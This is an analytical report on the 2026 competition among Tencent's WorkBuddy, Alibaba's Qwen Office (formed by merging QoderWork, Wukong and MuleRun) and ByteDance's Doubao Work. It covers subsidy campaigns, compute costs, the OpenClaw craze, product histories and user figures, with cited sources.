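# Doubao Work, WorkBuddy and Qwen Office: China's AI office-agent competition in 2026

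## What are AI office agents, and why did China's internet companies turn to them in 2026?

An AI office agent is software, built on a language model, that plans an office task, carries it out using tools and files, and delivers a finished result such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Three Chinese internet companies each released one in 2026. Tencent launched WorkBuddy in March. Alibaba opened Qwen Office for public testing on 3 August, after merging three earlier agents (QoderWork, Wukong and MuleRun). ByteDance followed with Doubao Work on 25 August. Most articles from the first half of the year refer to Alibaba's competing product as QoderWork, which Qwen Office had replaced by the time Doubao Work launched.

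A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to write and answer in ordinary language. A chatbot uses such a model to answer typed questions with text, which the user then has to act on. An office agent can work directly with the user's files. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Claude Cowork, an agent from the American company Anthropic, can read, analyse and change files already on the computer, and create new ones. In an example from Ars Technica's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Code-like for general computing* (2026), the user gives Cowork access to a folder of receipt photos, asks in plain words for an expense report, and gets back a completed one. A chatbot could explain how to lay out the report, but the user would still have to type in the sums.

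The line between chatbots and agents is blurry. Alibaba's consumer chatbot, Qwen, could already order bubble tea and plane tickets in February. Office agents differ in the jobs they do, most of which are routine. 菠萝 (2026), in *三大厂集体押注Agent，办公场景成AI落地主战场？*, cites the research firm iiMedia on the main uses in China: making slides (51.8%), analysing and charting spreadsheet data (38.2%) and sorting files in bulk (37.1%).

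Tencent is best known for the messaging app WeChat, Alibaba for online shopping, and ByteDance for TikTok. Each also runs a workplace platform, where a company's staff chat, write documents and hold meetings. Tencent's is WeCom, Alibaba's is DingTalk, and ByteDance's is Feishu, called Lark abroad. These platforms already hold much of the material for an office task. The Chinese research firm QuestMobile puts the overlap between their users at only 0.84% of the three apps' combined users, according to 徐 and 周 (2026), in *千问办公多端月活第一背后*. They also count the search company Baidu as a fourth entrant, because it too gathered its scattered agents into one office product between late July and early August.

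### The New Year campaigns

At the start of 2026, China's internet companies were spending heavily on their chatbots. Tencent began a 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) cash giveaway through its chatbot Yuanbao on 1 February, and Alibaba began a 3 billion yuan campaign of free food, shopping and entertainment for Qwen users on 6 February. Both dates come from Caixin Global's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). ByteDance made an exclusive deal for its chatbot, Doubao, with the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's Lunar New Year's Eve television show. ByteDance said Doubao handled 1.9 billion queries during the broadcast on 16 February.

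Kyle Chan, who follows Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Michigan Public (2026) that Alibaba wants Qwen to be the new "everything app", where people start everything they do online. On that view, giving away bubble tea is a cheap way to get people into the habit of using Qwen. But on 14 February, China's market regulator called in seven large platform companies and warned them against "excessive competition", Caixin Global reports.

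The campaigns did bring in huge numbers of daily users at their peak. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026) puts the peaks at 145 million for Doubao, 73.5 million for Qwen and 40.5 million for Yuanbao. Beyond Doubao's lead, these figures are uncertain. A second tracker, AICPB, whose data Pan and Goh reported for Reuters on 25 February, also had Doubao first, at above 100 million, but put Yuanbao second at 50 million and Qwen third at only 30 million. Tencent's own count for Yuanbao, over 50 million, is closer to AICPB's. Alibaba had not published a figure for Qwen by the end of March.

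Then the giveaways stopped. According to AICPB, all three apps lost daily users immediately after the peak, Yuanbao most sharply. Yicai Global writes that the traffic faded almost as quickly as it had arrived, and many accounts of the turn to office software start with this decline. The monthly figures are more mixed. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), using data from the firm Xsignal, reports that Qwen rose from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February, fell to between 170 and 190 million, and recovered to above 200 million in June. By June, Yuanbao had fallen to 79 million, nearly 40% below its February high, while Doubao had continued to grow, reaching 528 million.

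Alibaba ended the half-year with nearly three times the Qwen users it had in January, and ByteDance with more Doubao users than ever. Failure to keep users can explain a change of strategy at Tencent, but not at ByteDance, whose users stayed but were expensive to serve.

### What an extra user costs

A social app is expensive to build, but serving one more user costs almost nothing. Each new user makes the app more useful to their friends and also sees advertisements. An internet company could therefore lose money attracting users and earn it back later.

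A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a small unit of text, such as a short word or part of a long one, and companies count a model's use in tokens and often charge by them. Each token takes another round of computing on expensive chips, so twice as many questions need roughly twice as much computing. Users also don't get better answers when their friends join.

The volumes are hard to picture. In one minute of the gala, after a host invited viewers to take part, Doubao processed 63.3 billion tokens, according to Caixin Global (2026). By June, ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, was reporting more than 180 trillion tokens a day for the Doubao model, which works out at about 125 billion in an average minute. (The June figure covers all use of the model, so it is not a pure measure of the chatbot.)

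The Chinese outlet LatePost, cited by 菠萝, estimated that in the first half of 2026 the Doubao app had over 200 million daily users, took in less than 1 million yuan a day and used tens of millions of yuan of computing a day. LatePost valued the computing at Volcano Engine's public prices for outside customers. ByteDance's own cost is presumably lower, but even a tenth of that amount would exceed the app's revenue.

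Tencent's accounts give a firmer number, though for a wider group of products. Its adjusted operating profit for the first quarter was 75.6 billion yuan, up 9% from a year earlier. Without five new AI products, it would have been 84.4 billion yuan, up 17%. Those five include WorkBuddy and Tencent's coding tool CodeBuddy, so some of the 8.8 billion yuan difference, often described as the cost of the chatbot war, was already going into agents for work.

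Agents do not solve the cost problem either. If anything, they make it worse, because a single agent task runs the model more times and calls more outside tools than answering a question does (杜 and 罗, 2026, *AI App月报*). Demand can suddenly exceed the supply of chips. On 19 July, for example, the company behind the chatbot Kimi stopped taking new consumer subscriptions so that it could serve existing subscribers.

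Office work appealed to these companies because customers might pay for it. A firm has a reason to pay for an agent that saves a day of an accountant's time, while a person asking for a New Year greeting mostly has no reason to pay. Anthropic was also an example of a company making money this way. 杜 and 罗 note that its revenue was rising fast in the same weeks as the giveaways because of Claude Code, its paid agent for programmers.

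It is unclear whether Chinese firms will pay in the same way. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the business software company AInnovation, told Yicai that they are not yet used to paying for software subscriptions, and that they buy to cut costs, not to try new technology. China's internet companies pursued office agents anyway. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had substantially reduced spending on Yuanbao after the app fell short of its hopes, according to TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026). Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026) reports that Tencent and ByteDance both released new user figures for their office agents the same day.

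### OpenClaw and its Chinese copies

The companies wanted something other than a chatbot because of cost. A major reason they chose agents was OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It first came out in November 2025 under another name. A user installs it, connects it to a language model and gives it jobs through an ordinary messaging app.

OpenClaw became a craze in China, where people called it "the lobster" and running it "raising lobsters". 增长黑盒's *中国Openclaw生态现状* (2026), a survey report on its users, describes small advertisements in office lifts offering to come and install it for 499 yuan. By the end of April, WeChat's own index of searches and mentions had fallen more than 75% from its peak, downloads had halved, and people had begun charging 299 yuan to remove it.

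Chinese firms released copies within weeks. IDC, the market research company, lists Tencent's QClaw and Volcano Engine's ArkClaw among them. Ren (2026), in *ByteDance's Feishu Updates OpenClaw-Style AI Agent*, adds Feishu's agent Aily and Baidu's DuClaw, which runs in a web page with nothing to install. Most of them tried to make set-up easier, work better with Chinese apps and address worries about security. Ren also includes WorkBuddy, which shows that in March there was no firm line between general agents and office agents.

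QuestMobile found that OpenClaw-style products averaged only 600,000 to 700,000 monthly users between April and June, with growth slowing markedly in June. 徐 and 周 blame the products. They argue that an agent that can supposedly do anything gives people no particular reason to open it each day. It also lived in a separate app, away from the chats and documents where people worked, and its access to files and company data created a security risk that someone had to manage. They say office software addresses these problems because it has definite tasks, staff already have it open, and it has existing rules about who may see what.

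This is plausible, but it also suits Alibaba, whose Qwen Office the article goes on to praise at length. Some of the shortfall may just be the end of a fad, since the copies came out in March, at the height of the craze, and QuestMobile's figures begin in April, as interest in OpenClaw was collapsing. Even so, the craze gave a real push to companies' plans for agents, Sun Zhenya, a research manager at IDC China, told 徐 and 周's publication. It was the first time many of their managers had seen an agent complete a complicated job from start to finish.

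### Which foreign agents set the pattern

The excitement came from OpenClaw, but the finished products look more like Claude Cowork. Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a "research preview", at first only for subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. *这届AI办公，名字比产品还难用* (姚, 2026), a column complaining that all these products have the same name, gives the dates. Alibaba's QoderWork went into public testing on 12 February. WorkBuddy opened to the public on 9 March, the same day Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, which went on general sale on 16 June. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work arrived on 9 July. Of the three American products, only Claude Cowork came out early enough for the first Chinese agents to have followed it.

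The Chinese companies may have copied Cowork. A month is very little time to build such a product from nothing, but it is long enough to put a new interface on an existing agent, and all of these companies already had one. Cowork itself grew out of Claude Code after Anthropic noticed its marketing and data staff using the coding tool for other work. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, had long argued that Claude Code was a "general agent" in disguise, able to do anything a computer can do through code or typed commands.

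QoderWork came from Alibaba's coding product Qoder in the same way, and WorkBuddy came from the team behind CodeBuddy. ByteDance's coding agent TRAE SOLO became TRAE Work on 9 June, after its makers found people writing marketing plans with it. According to 姚, the step was short because a coding agent can already read a folder of files, split a job into parts, run tools for a long stretch, show what it has changed and, often, undo it. Most of an office agent is the same, but it works on a folder of documents instead of code and produces a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file instead of a program. The Chinese companies probably took the name and packaging from Cowork, along with some confidence that the product would sell, while the underlying technology was largely their own.

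### Timeline, March to December 2026

The market grew slowly until the summer and then very fast. By October it had 193 million monthly users, according to QuestMobile figures reported in *QuestMobile：AI办公应用规模三个月增长84.4%* (叶, 2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Tencent opens WorkBuddy to the public; Microsoft announces Copilot Cowork | 姚 |
| 19 March | ByteDance announces an OpenClaw-style update of Feishu's agent Aily | Ren |
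| End of April | OpenClaw downloads in China are down to half their peak | 增长黑盒 |
| 9 June | ByteDance renames TRAE SOLO as TRAE Work | 姚 |
| 9 July | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work | 姚 |
| 20 July to 3 August | Tencent moves QClaw under WorkBuddy; ByteDance splits up Feishu and moves its product team to Doubao; Alibaba opens Qwen Office for public testing | 菠萝 |
| 25 August | ByteDance launches Doubao Work | Yicai Global |
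| 18 November | Tencent and ByteDance publish user figures for WorkBuddy and Doubao Work | Yicai Global |
| 1 December | News of a QuestMobile report that ranks Qwen Office first by monthly users in October, ahead of WorkBuddy and Doubao Work | 叶 |

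## How did Tencent's WorkBuddy gain its early lead?

Tencent opened WorkBuddy to the public on 9 March 2026. In June it had 20.97 million visits, more than the next two products combined, according to a count by the research firm Analysys cited by 李梦冉 (2026) in *腾讯、阿里、字节，大战AI办公*. 杜 and 罗 report that it still ranked first by monthly users in August. The CodeBuddy team at Tencent Cloud built WorkBuddy, Chen reports in *Tencent launches WorkBuddy AI agent as OpenClaw craze spreads*, and it shares an architecture, user accounts and billing with CodeBuddy.

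### From coding tool to office agent

Tencent almost had no CodeBuddy team. Its cloud business had bought coding.net, a service where programmers store and test code, but coding.net kept losing money. In 钛媒体's *WorkBuddy这一年*, Dowson Tong, who runs the cloud business, recalls that Tencent closed several loss-making products to cut costs and at one point planned to shrink its developer tools too. *WorkBuddy这一年* also includes remarks from Wang Shengjie, WorkBuddy's product lead, who had spent three years on CodeBuddy and found that people outside software struggled to use it. But Wang thought that making a complicated slide deck was about as hard for an AI as writing code, so the same technology should be able to do both.

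Claude Cowork gave Wang the idea for WorkBuddy in early January. Wang and a few colleagues built a prototype on Tencent's own platform and showed it to the boss. After two all-night sessions, they got version 0.01 running inside Tencent on 17 January, five days after Cowork came out. Chen instead dates the internal test to 6 February. Tencent says more than 2,000 of its non-technical staff tried WorkBuddy for data analysis and office chores before the launch.

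The first version was an ordinary desktop program with more than 20 skills (packaged instructions for a particular kind of job). It supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and could split a job into steps and run several agents at once. CnTechPost's *Tencent debuts WorkBuddy as easy-to-use version of OpenClaw* (2026) describes commuters using their phones to send voice commands to their office computers, which then do research or write articles. Users could send commands through WeCom, Tencent's older messaging app QQ, or the rival platforms Feishu and DingTalk.

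WorkBuddy was easier to start using than OpenClaw, which was difficult to set up on a computer or rented server. Users needed no server and could download WorkBuddy and spend as little as a minute on settings. The models were already connected, so users didn't need an account with a model company. Tencent Cloud's *What is Workbuddy?* says users in China could also claim 5,000 free credits until 31 March, which covered their first tasks.

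Launch coverage called WorkBuddy Tencent's version of OpenClaw. Wang rejects the label and says WorkBuddy contains none of OpenClaw's code, although it can run skills made for OpenClaw. WorkBuddy also gave its agent less freedom than OpenClaw did, requiring users to put a task in a particular folder and approve dangerous commands.

### Timing and easy set-up

WorkBuddy opened on 9 March, during a craze for OpenClaw. Three days earlier, Tencent had offered free OpenClaw installation outside its Shenzhen headquarters, and about 1,000 people came. A Tencent Cloud manager who was there remembers a 62-year-old mother installing it for her child and a retired aerospace engineer, according to 雷峰网's *腾讯的 Agent 布局，不止 WorkBuddy*. On the second-hand marketplace Xianyu, daily sales of OpenClaw-related services had risen 150% in a month. Tencent had to increase its computing resources tenfold on the day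 WorkBuddy opened, 钛媒体 reports. Jiang Qingyun, an agent developer, told 李梦冉 that WorkBuddy rose largely because it caught this craze.

An early start is a weak explanation for WorkBuddy's lead over Alibaba, which fully opened QoderWork on 3 March, six days before WorkBuddy. QoderWork launched during the same craze with much the same selling point, that it worked straight after installation, yet in June it had well under half of WorkBuddy's visits. Alibaba's practice of running several agents at once does not explain the gap either, since QoderWork and Wukong together still had less than half. WorkBuddy did have a head start over ByteDance, which turned its coding agent into TRAE Work only on 9 June.

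Easy set-up is a better-supported explanation. People had been paying strangers to install OpenClaw, so there was clearly demand for an agent they could install themselves. In October, Wang Huixing, Tencent Cloud's chief technology officer, told a company conference about a large manufacturer where more than 1,000 employees were using WorkBuddy before their employer had bought it (speech printed in IT168, *腾讯王慧星：不绑定模型与工具，打造一个更开放的WorkBuddy生态*, 2026). The manufacturer's managers did not want to ban the tool, but they worried about company data ending up on employees' own devices. Wang told this story to sell the business version, but a program that staff can install without asking the IT department can be expected to spread this way.

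Another of Wang Huixing's examples is a steamed-bun seller in Changsha who used to spend half an hour copying more than 100 orders from a group chat by hand. WorkBuddy now sorts them into an order calendar. The seller had been a designer at a big technology company and so may not be typical, but few bun sellers would set up a server to take orders.

All this explains why WorkBuddy did better than OpenClaw. It does much less to explain why it did better than QoderWork.

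### Models, WeChat and fast releases

WorkBuddy let users choose among several companies' models from the start. Jiang sees this as a clever way round a weakness, because Tencent's own models were not the strongest but it could charge credits whichever model did the work. Tong describes it as giving users the choice, and says the automatic setting sends simple tasks to cheaper models and hard ones to more capable ones.

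It is doubtful that the choice of models attracted many people. Tencent released its own Hy3 model on 6 July, and within weeks Analysys found that over 60% of the WorkBuddy users who picked a model themselves chose Hy3. This suggests that outside models were not the main attraction by then. But the figure excludes users who stayed on the automatic setting, and it is weak evidence about the spring, when WorkBuddy built its lead without Hy3.

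WeChat could have helped WorkBuddy in two ways, which accounts of its success often conflate. The first is as a remote control for sending tasks from a phone. But at launch, this was the main feature of a different Tencent agent, QClaw. CnTechPost's *Tencent expands desktop AI lineup with QClaw following WorkBuddy debut* (2026) contrasts the two products on this point. WorkBuddy at first took messages from WeCom and QQ. It also supported WeChat by late May, when Tencent released an international version, according to TechNode's *Tencent launches WorkBuddy productivity AI agent for global users* (2026). QClaw ranked below QoderWork in June, so control from WeChat was not enough to win.

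WeChat and WeCom also give Tencent a place to find users. Li Yingtao, a partner at the consultancy 嘉世咨询, told 李梦冉 that Tencent can win customers cheaply because so many people already use the two apps every day. This is plausible, and Alibaba lacked this advantage, but Li gives no figure for how many WorkBuddy users came that way.

Tencent's preferred evidence is its pace. Wang Huixing counted 100 major versions and 9 billion task requests by the end of October, and said token use had grown 50-fold since March. Releases averaged about three a week, the same rate as in the first three months, when the team put out more than 40. "Major" must be a loose term, since the program's version number had only reached 5.8.0 by the middle of October. Wang also did not define a task request, which might be a whole report or a one-line correction.

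Frequent releases probably help a new product whose users keep finding faults. But nobody has compared Tencent's release rate with Alibaba's or ByteDance's, and a product that is already winning also gets more engineers, so the frequent releases may be partly a result of WorkBuddy's lead. The 9 billion requests are evidence of heavy use, but they don't explain why people started using the product.

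Tencent talks less about its spending than about other explanations for WorkBuddy's early lead. TechNode's *Tencent reportedly makes WorkBuddy a top strategic AI priority* (2026) said on 10 August that the company was increasing advertising and computing resources for the product. This may well have helped in August, when monthly users rose by 73%, but WorkBuddy was already first in June. The free credits in March are a more likely explanation for its lead in the early months, although Tencent has not said how many people claimed them or kept using WorkBuddy after the credits ran out.

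The best explanation for WorkBuddy's early lead is probably that it was a working product, opened to the public at the height of the craze, from a company that could put it in front of almost every office worker in China. The most useful comparisons, QoderWork and QClaw, each lacked part of that combination. QoderWork was well timed and easy to install but did not have Tencent's reach. QClaw had Tencent's reach and the link to WeChat, but it was still in internal testing when WorkBuddy opened to everyone, and it did not have three years of CodeBuddy behind it. This explanation is an inference from three products, and no one has tested it.

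### QClaw joins WorkBuddy's department

Tencent started the year with two teams pursuing the same opportunity. The Information traces QClaw to Shuyu Zhang, a newly hired product manager who became obsessed with OpenClaw and wanted a version that people could install with one click and control from WeChat. Caixin Global's *Tencent Moves to Bring OpenClaw AI Assistant Into WeChat* (2026) reports that Tencent's PC Manager team, which normally makes a Windows utility, unveiled QClaw on 9 March, the day WorkBuddy launched.

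By summer WorkBuddy could also take tasks from WeChat, so Tencent had less reason to keep the two teams apart. On 20 July it moved QClaw's business and part of its team into the cloud department that runs WorkBuddy. It did not merge the products, and QClaw was to keep operating independently. 杜 and 罗 call the move the starting gun for the summer's contest, because Alibaba and Baidu combined their own agents about two weeks later. The move cannot have caused WorkBuddy's lead, which Analysys had already measured. Tencent probably put QClaw's staff in WorkBuddy's department because WorkBuddy was already ahead.

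### The open platform and Buddy One

Tencent was also turning WorkBuddy from a program for individuals into a product it could sell to organisations. The business version, released on 5 June, added agents that run in the cloud around the clock, projects that staff and agents share, and an administrator's console (IT168, *腾讯云发布WorkBuddy企业版与办公智能体套件，开创效率办公新范式*, 2026). Eleven days later, Tencent announced an edition for civil servants across Guangdong province (李, *“上岸”的Agent*, 2026).

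Tencent launched an open platform for WorkBuddy on 2 September. Outside developers could already write skills for WorkBuddy, and the platform let them build its agent into their own products. More than 100 partners joined at the launch, including over 30 software firms such as the broker GF Securities, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Opens WorkBuddy Platform to Third Parties in Enterprise AI Push* (2026). Yicai Global's *Tencent Launches WorkBuddy Open Platform With Access to Underlying Agent Capabilities* (2026) also lists hardware makers, including Anker and the smart-glasses company Rokid, and mentions nine jointly branded devices. Tencent had tried a smaller version in June, a partner programme with 23 founding members.

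虎嗅网's *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* (2026) reports that the platform listed more than 200,000 skills by mid-November. But anyone can add to a catalogue like this, some of the entries may be old OpenClaw skills, and it is unknown how many of the skills people use regularly. Still, the number shows that developers thought WorkBuddy's users were worth reaching.

Buddy One, released on 29 October, is Tencent's attempt to connect its own office products in the same way. It makes WorkBuddy the starting point for work and connects it to Tencent Docs, Tencent Meeting and ima, an app for storing and searching personal or team knowledge. Companies can also connect their internal systems and agents from other suppliers. In Tencent Docs, the user sets the topic of a presentation, the agent finds material and drafts the slides, and both can then edit the same file. Wang Huixing said a detailed presentation that used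 to take two days now takes an hour or two. Source material, drafts and finished files go into a shared library built on Tencent's online storage, so later tasks can use them.

On the same day, WorkBuddy added a remote-control feature that lets users manage its tasks from a phone (Wu, 2026, *Tencent's WorkBuddy adds remote control*).

### Two assistants in WeCom

WeCom is the obvious place for an office agent, and it has its own assistant. In June, 黄 reported in *企业微信Agent内测悄启 主打企业提效经营* that Tencent was testing Dayuan (大圆), which opens when a user swipes left on any WeCom page. It uses what is on the screen and the company's chats, documents, emails and calendars. A user can ask it what a busy group chat is about and how to reply, or what conclusion to draw from a table of figures. At that stage it mostly answered questions and left the work itself to the user.

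Critics saw WeCom as Tencent's weak point. In July, 窦文雪 (2026) argued in *AI办公，阿里得靠“千问办公”换个打法* that WeCom is good at connecting staff with customers but poor at bringing in a company's processes and data, and that Dayuan had started late. After ByteDance launched Doubao Work with Feishu's product team involved, 钛媒体's *腾讯 WorkBuddy，学不会豆包工作？* asked whether Tencent would combine WorkBuddy and WeCom too.

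Tencent linked WorkBuddy and WeCom on 14 October but kept both assistants. WorkBuddy now appears as a bot in WeCom's contact list, and users can message it or add it to group chats. People can also sign in to WorkBuddy with a WeCom account and let it use ten kinds of company data and functions, within limits set by their employer, according to IT168's *腾讯AI办公再进一步，企业微信与WorkBuddy 深度联合* (2026). Access to messages was new. Earlier links to WeCom ran through a separate connector, according to DoNews' *WorkBuddy住进企业微信，AI同事几分靠谱？* (2026).

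WorkBuddy and WeCom are still not fully integrated. In a hands-on test, 凤凰网's *腾讯WorkBuddy、企业微信联手了！实测后：爽* (2026) found that users can call WorkBuddy from inside Dayuan, but that data from an existing WorkBuddy account does not carry over to the WeCom one, and that WorkBuddy's handling of approvals is limited. 虎嗅网, citing a Tencent employee, describes two systems running in parallel, whereas Feishu and DingTalk build an assistant directly into the chat window. WeCom's agent controls WorkBuddy's access to sensitive information, such as chat records, and passes it on only after authorisation.

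Employees now have to know which of the two assistants to ask, though there is a case for this arrangement. WeCom carries conversations with 750 million WeChat users a day, many of them customers who never agreed to have an agent read their messages, so a gatekeeper makes sense, even if it doesn't have to be a second assistant. The two assistants also draw on different information. Dayuan relies on what is in WeCom. When the DoNews reporter, who had no record of work in WeCom, asked WorkBuddy for a summary of recent work, it used its own past conversations and the files on the reporter's computer.

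Tencent's managers gave a more flattering account at a staff meeting for the company's 28th anniversary, where they described WorkBuddy as its first successful "AI native" product, meaning one built around AI from the start. They said half of Tencent's forces should defend the existing businesses like an army, and the other half should go out like a navy to find more such products. In Tencent's 18 November results, chairman Ma Huateng said the company believed WorkBuddy was now China's largest AI application by daily token use, according to 东方财富网's *WorkBuddy日活超千万，云收入同比增长35%* (2026).

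This is a fair description of WorkBuddy, which grew out of a coding agent, had no older office software to protect, and took the lead months before it could read a WeCom message. However, most of what Tencent has since connected to it is older software, and WeCom's team has its own assistant to support. That mattered little when individuals were downloading WorkBuddy for themselves, but it matters more to a company choosing one system for all its staff, especially when ByteDance and Alibaba can offer an agent from the same organisation that runs their workplace platform.

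## Why did Alibaba merge QoderWork, Wukong and MuleRun?

By the summer of 2026, Alibaba had three agents that did much the same office work, built by three teams competing for the same computing power and engineers. One Alibaba insider said the merger was meant to solve this problem, which is a good reason to merge. But a management crisis at DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace platform, had more to do with why the merger came in July and why Alibaba gave its most successful agent to the manager who had built one of the others.

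### QoderWork

Ding Yu's team at Alibaba Cloud created QoderWork after releasing the coding product Qoder in August 2025. Five people built the first working version in seven days, without a product manager, according to 钛媒体's *新Qoder“不止于编程”，阿里AI办公赛马又起*.

The program ran on the user's own computer. Ding's team began with local files, then added Word, Excel, PowerPoint, the web browser and links to DingTalk, Feishu, WeChat and WeCom. People could use it without buying Alibaba's business software. *报道称阿里拟整合 QoderWork、悟空、MuleRun 三大 Agent 产品* (杨, 2026) reports that later additions included sets of skills for finance, law and marketing, and a memory feature.

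On 12 June Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told the QoderWork team that their product ranked first among all the group's AI tools in daily users, weekly users and tokens. *谁来给阿里Agent扛旗？* (李炤锋, 2026) calls this an internal measure. That is almost certainly right, because Alibaba's chatbot Qwen had far more users that June than QoderWork, which received only 7.88 million visits by Analysys's count. Wu was most likely talking about the tools that Alibaba's own staff use. The ranking is still informative, because staff could also use Wukong. One employee told 李炤锋 that they now used QoderWork almost exclusively.

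### Wukong

DingTalk built Wukong and launched it in March as a work platform for companies. Wukong had its own desktop program, but its main attraction was that it could use a company's DingTalk accounts, permissions and applications to handle documents, meetings and spreadsheets. Chen Hang, DingTalk's founder and then its chief executive, promoted it heavily and personally asked the heads of other Alibaba businesses to connect their systems to it. DingTalk also began to open on a conversation with the AI, and the list of messages moved to second place in the menu.

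Employees told 李炤锋 that Wukong sometimes failed to distinguish between adding text to the end of a DingTalk document and overwriting existing text. Some edits deleted images or replaced content with the word "loading". One employee asked it to post a message in a group and tag some colleagues, but it typed the tags as plain text, so the colleagues got no alert.

These are anonymous complaints from inside one company, and 李炤锋 warns that they do not represent all users. 窦文雪 repeats some of them from the same article, which is not independent confirmation. But a separate report for the business magazine Caijing, 吴俊宇's *阿里将推出千问办公，旗下三款智能体合并* (2026), also describes Wukong as half-finished for a long time. Analysys counted only 1.31 million visits to Wukong in June, a sixth of QoderWork's, though its count covers desktop products and may miss people who used Wukong inside DingTalk. The complaints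 about documents are the most damaging, because working with DingTalk was the reason to choose Wukong over QoderWork.

### MuleRun

Another start-up team inside Alibaba Cloud, led by Chen Yusen, built MuleRun. It ran on remote servers, so a long task could continue day and night without the user's computer. It could also make web pages and generate media, according to 魏蔚's *“豆包工作”上场* (2026). Its customers were mainly abroad, and it targeted small firms and individuals who wanted to hand over repetitive work without needing technical knowledge.

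窦文雪 reports that MuleRun has business users in 43 countries and regions, including Japan, Brazil and Mexico. Thirty-four percent of its users paid more than $200 in a month. Paying users used it on 2.6 working days a week and had it complete 13 tasks a week, or about five per day of use.

Those are the habits of people who find a tool useful. But the figures are all proportions and averages, and 窦文雪 does not give the total number of customers, so they don't show how large the business is. The article does describe MuleRun's commercial progress as still at an early stage.

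### What the internal competition cost

Chinese technology companies call this approach "horse racing", in which several teams chase the same opportunity and management later backs the winner. Wu had endorsed a version of it in a letter to staff in May 2025. He allowed several businesses to join the same important projects, but said the final choice should serve the long-term interests of the whole group.

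At first, each of the three agents handled a different kind of work. They began to compete in early 2026, when MuleRun started promoting itself for general tasks and Wukong got its own desktop program, according to 钛媒体.

An Alibaba insider told 吴俊宇 that having three products was a sign of lively innovation, but that their functions overlapped and they split limited computing and research resources. Customers also had to work out how QoderWork, Wukong and MuleRun differed. None of the three carried the name Qwen, Alibaba's best-known AI brand.

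Nobody has published a figure for how much computing or engineering time the overlap wasted. The race also had a benefit, because it left Alibaba with QoderWork to fall back on. If Alibaba had picked one team at the start, DingTalk would have been the obvious choice, since it already had the business customers, and Alibaba would have had only Wukong.

Outside pressure made Alibaba's overlapping products harder to defend. In its first-quarter results, Tencent said WorkBuddy had the most daily users of any productivity agent in China, and that WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy together kept more than 60% of their active users. Alibaba's results gave investors little idea of how QoderWork or Wukong was doing.

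### The merger, June to August

The merger began with a dispute over how DingTalk treated its staff. In early June a former employee posted a long essay on Alibaba's internal network about the rise and fall of ONE, a DingTalk AI project, and how managers had run its team. On 10 June the committee of Alibaba's partners, who are its most senior managers, criticised those methods as contrary to the company's culture. Chen Hang stepped down the next day, and Chen Yusen replaced him.

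Chen Yusen, born in 1992, founded a cybersecurity company at 22 and later sold it to Alibaba Cloud. In his first letter to DingTalk's staff, on 18 June, he announced a new Wukong division that combined Wukong's developers with those of his own MuleRun. Shu Junliang, MuleRun's chief technology officer, took charge of the division. Chen also brought DingTalk's sales, delivery and customer support teams into one department.

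Ding Yu's team was meanwhile preparing a major QoderWork release and planned to compete with WorkBuddy for several more months. On 2 July, less than three weeks after Wu's praise, news broke that Alibaba would build a new product on QoderWork, add the abilities of Wukong and MuleRun, and put Chen Yusen in charge. Alibaba told reporters that existing services would upgrade smoothly and users would keep all their rights. Ding kept the coding business, but QoderWork and about a dozen of its staff left his team, and some of them moved to DingTalk's Hangzhou offices that evening.

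WorkBuddy's lead may well have influenced the merger, but Tencent's reorganisation of 20 July can't have prompted it, because Alibaba had decided 18 days earlier.

钛媒体 argues that the job went to Chen Yusen rather than Ding, whose product had won, because Chen controlled more of what Alibaba needed to sell an agent to companies, including MuleRun's cloud technology and DingTalk's customers and sales staff. This is persuasive, and another, simpler reason is that two of the three products already reported to Chen by July, and moving a dozen people to DingTalk was much easier than the reverse.

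Alibaba would probably have merged its agents anyway because they overlapped. But Chen Hang had spent months pressing other departments to adopt Wukong, and it is hard to imagine him agreeing to build its successor on QoderWork. Chen Yusen had less at stake in Wukong, although he had a competing product of his own. The new product's first internal test version ran on MuleRun's technology, and the team later rebuilt it on QoderWork's.

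On 24 July, TechNode's *Alibaba reportedly tests standalone Qwen Office product* (2026) described the internal tests and said the product would be separate from Alibaba's Qwen chatbot. Public testing began on 3 August. The Wukong division became the Qwen Office division, and Chen Yusen ran both that division and DingTalk.

### What each product contributed

QoderWork supplied the technical base and the ability to work with files and programs on the user's computer. MuleRun's strength was running long tasks in the cloud, and Wukong's was its connection to DingTalk.

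*千问办公实测* (骁云, 2026), a trial published the day after public testing began, illustrates how these fit together. A journalist who worried about missing foreign AI news overnight had Qwen Office collect it and write a daily report. The task ran in the cloud on a schedule, and the report was in a DingTalk group the next morning. QoderWork was a desktop program and was not built to run all night on a remote machine. Posting to the group is the kind of job Wukong was meant to do. The trial reads like promotion in places, and it does not say which product's code handled each step, so this breakdown is an inference from what the earlier products could do.

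The managers of the merged product, Chen Yusen and Shu Junliang, came from MuleRun, which had the smallest presence in China of the three products. Shu now heads product and development.

### From public testing to version 2.0

Alibaba added features for companies almost immediately. On 12 August it released a shared skill library, which lets the whole company use a skill that one employee creates, according to DoNews. The desktop program reached version 1.0 on 24 August, the day before ByteDance launched Doubao Work.

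Chen Yusen made his first public appearance as head of Qwen Office at Alibaba's cloud conference in Hangzhou, which opened on 22 September. The main release was Enterprise Context, which condenses a company's documents, chats and other records into a form that agents can search, and keeps it up to date. *千问办公推出软硬“全家桶”！* (李水青, 2026) gives the example of the tea chain Guming, which often changes its menu and has to tell nearly 10,000 shop workers about the new rules. A worker can ask an agent where to hang a poster and get the current answer. Much of the material comes from documents in Feishu, which belongs to ByteDance, so Qwen Office was more than an add-on for DingTalk customers.

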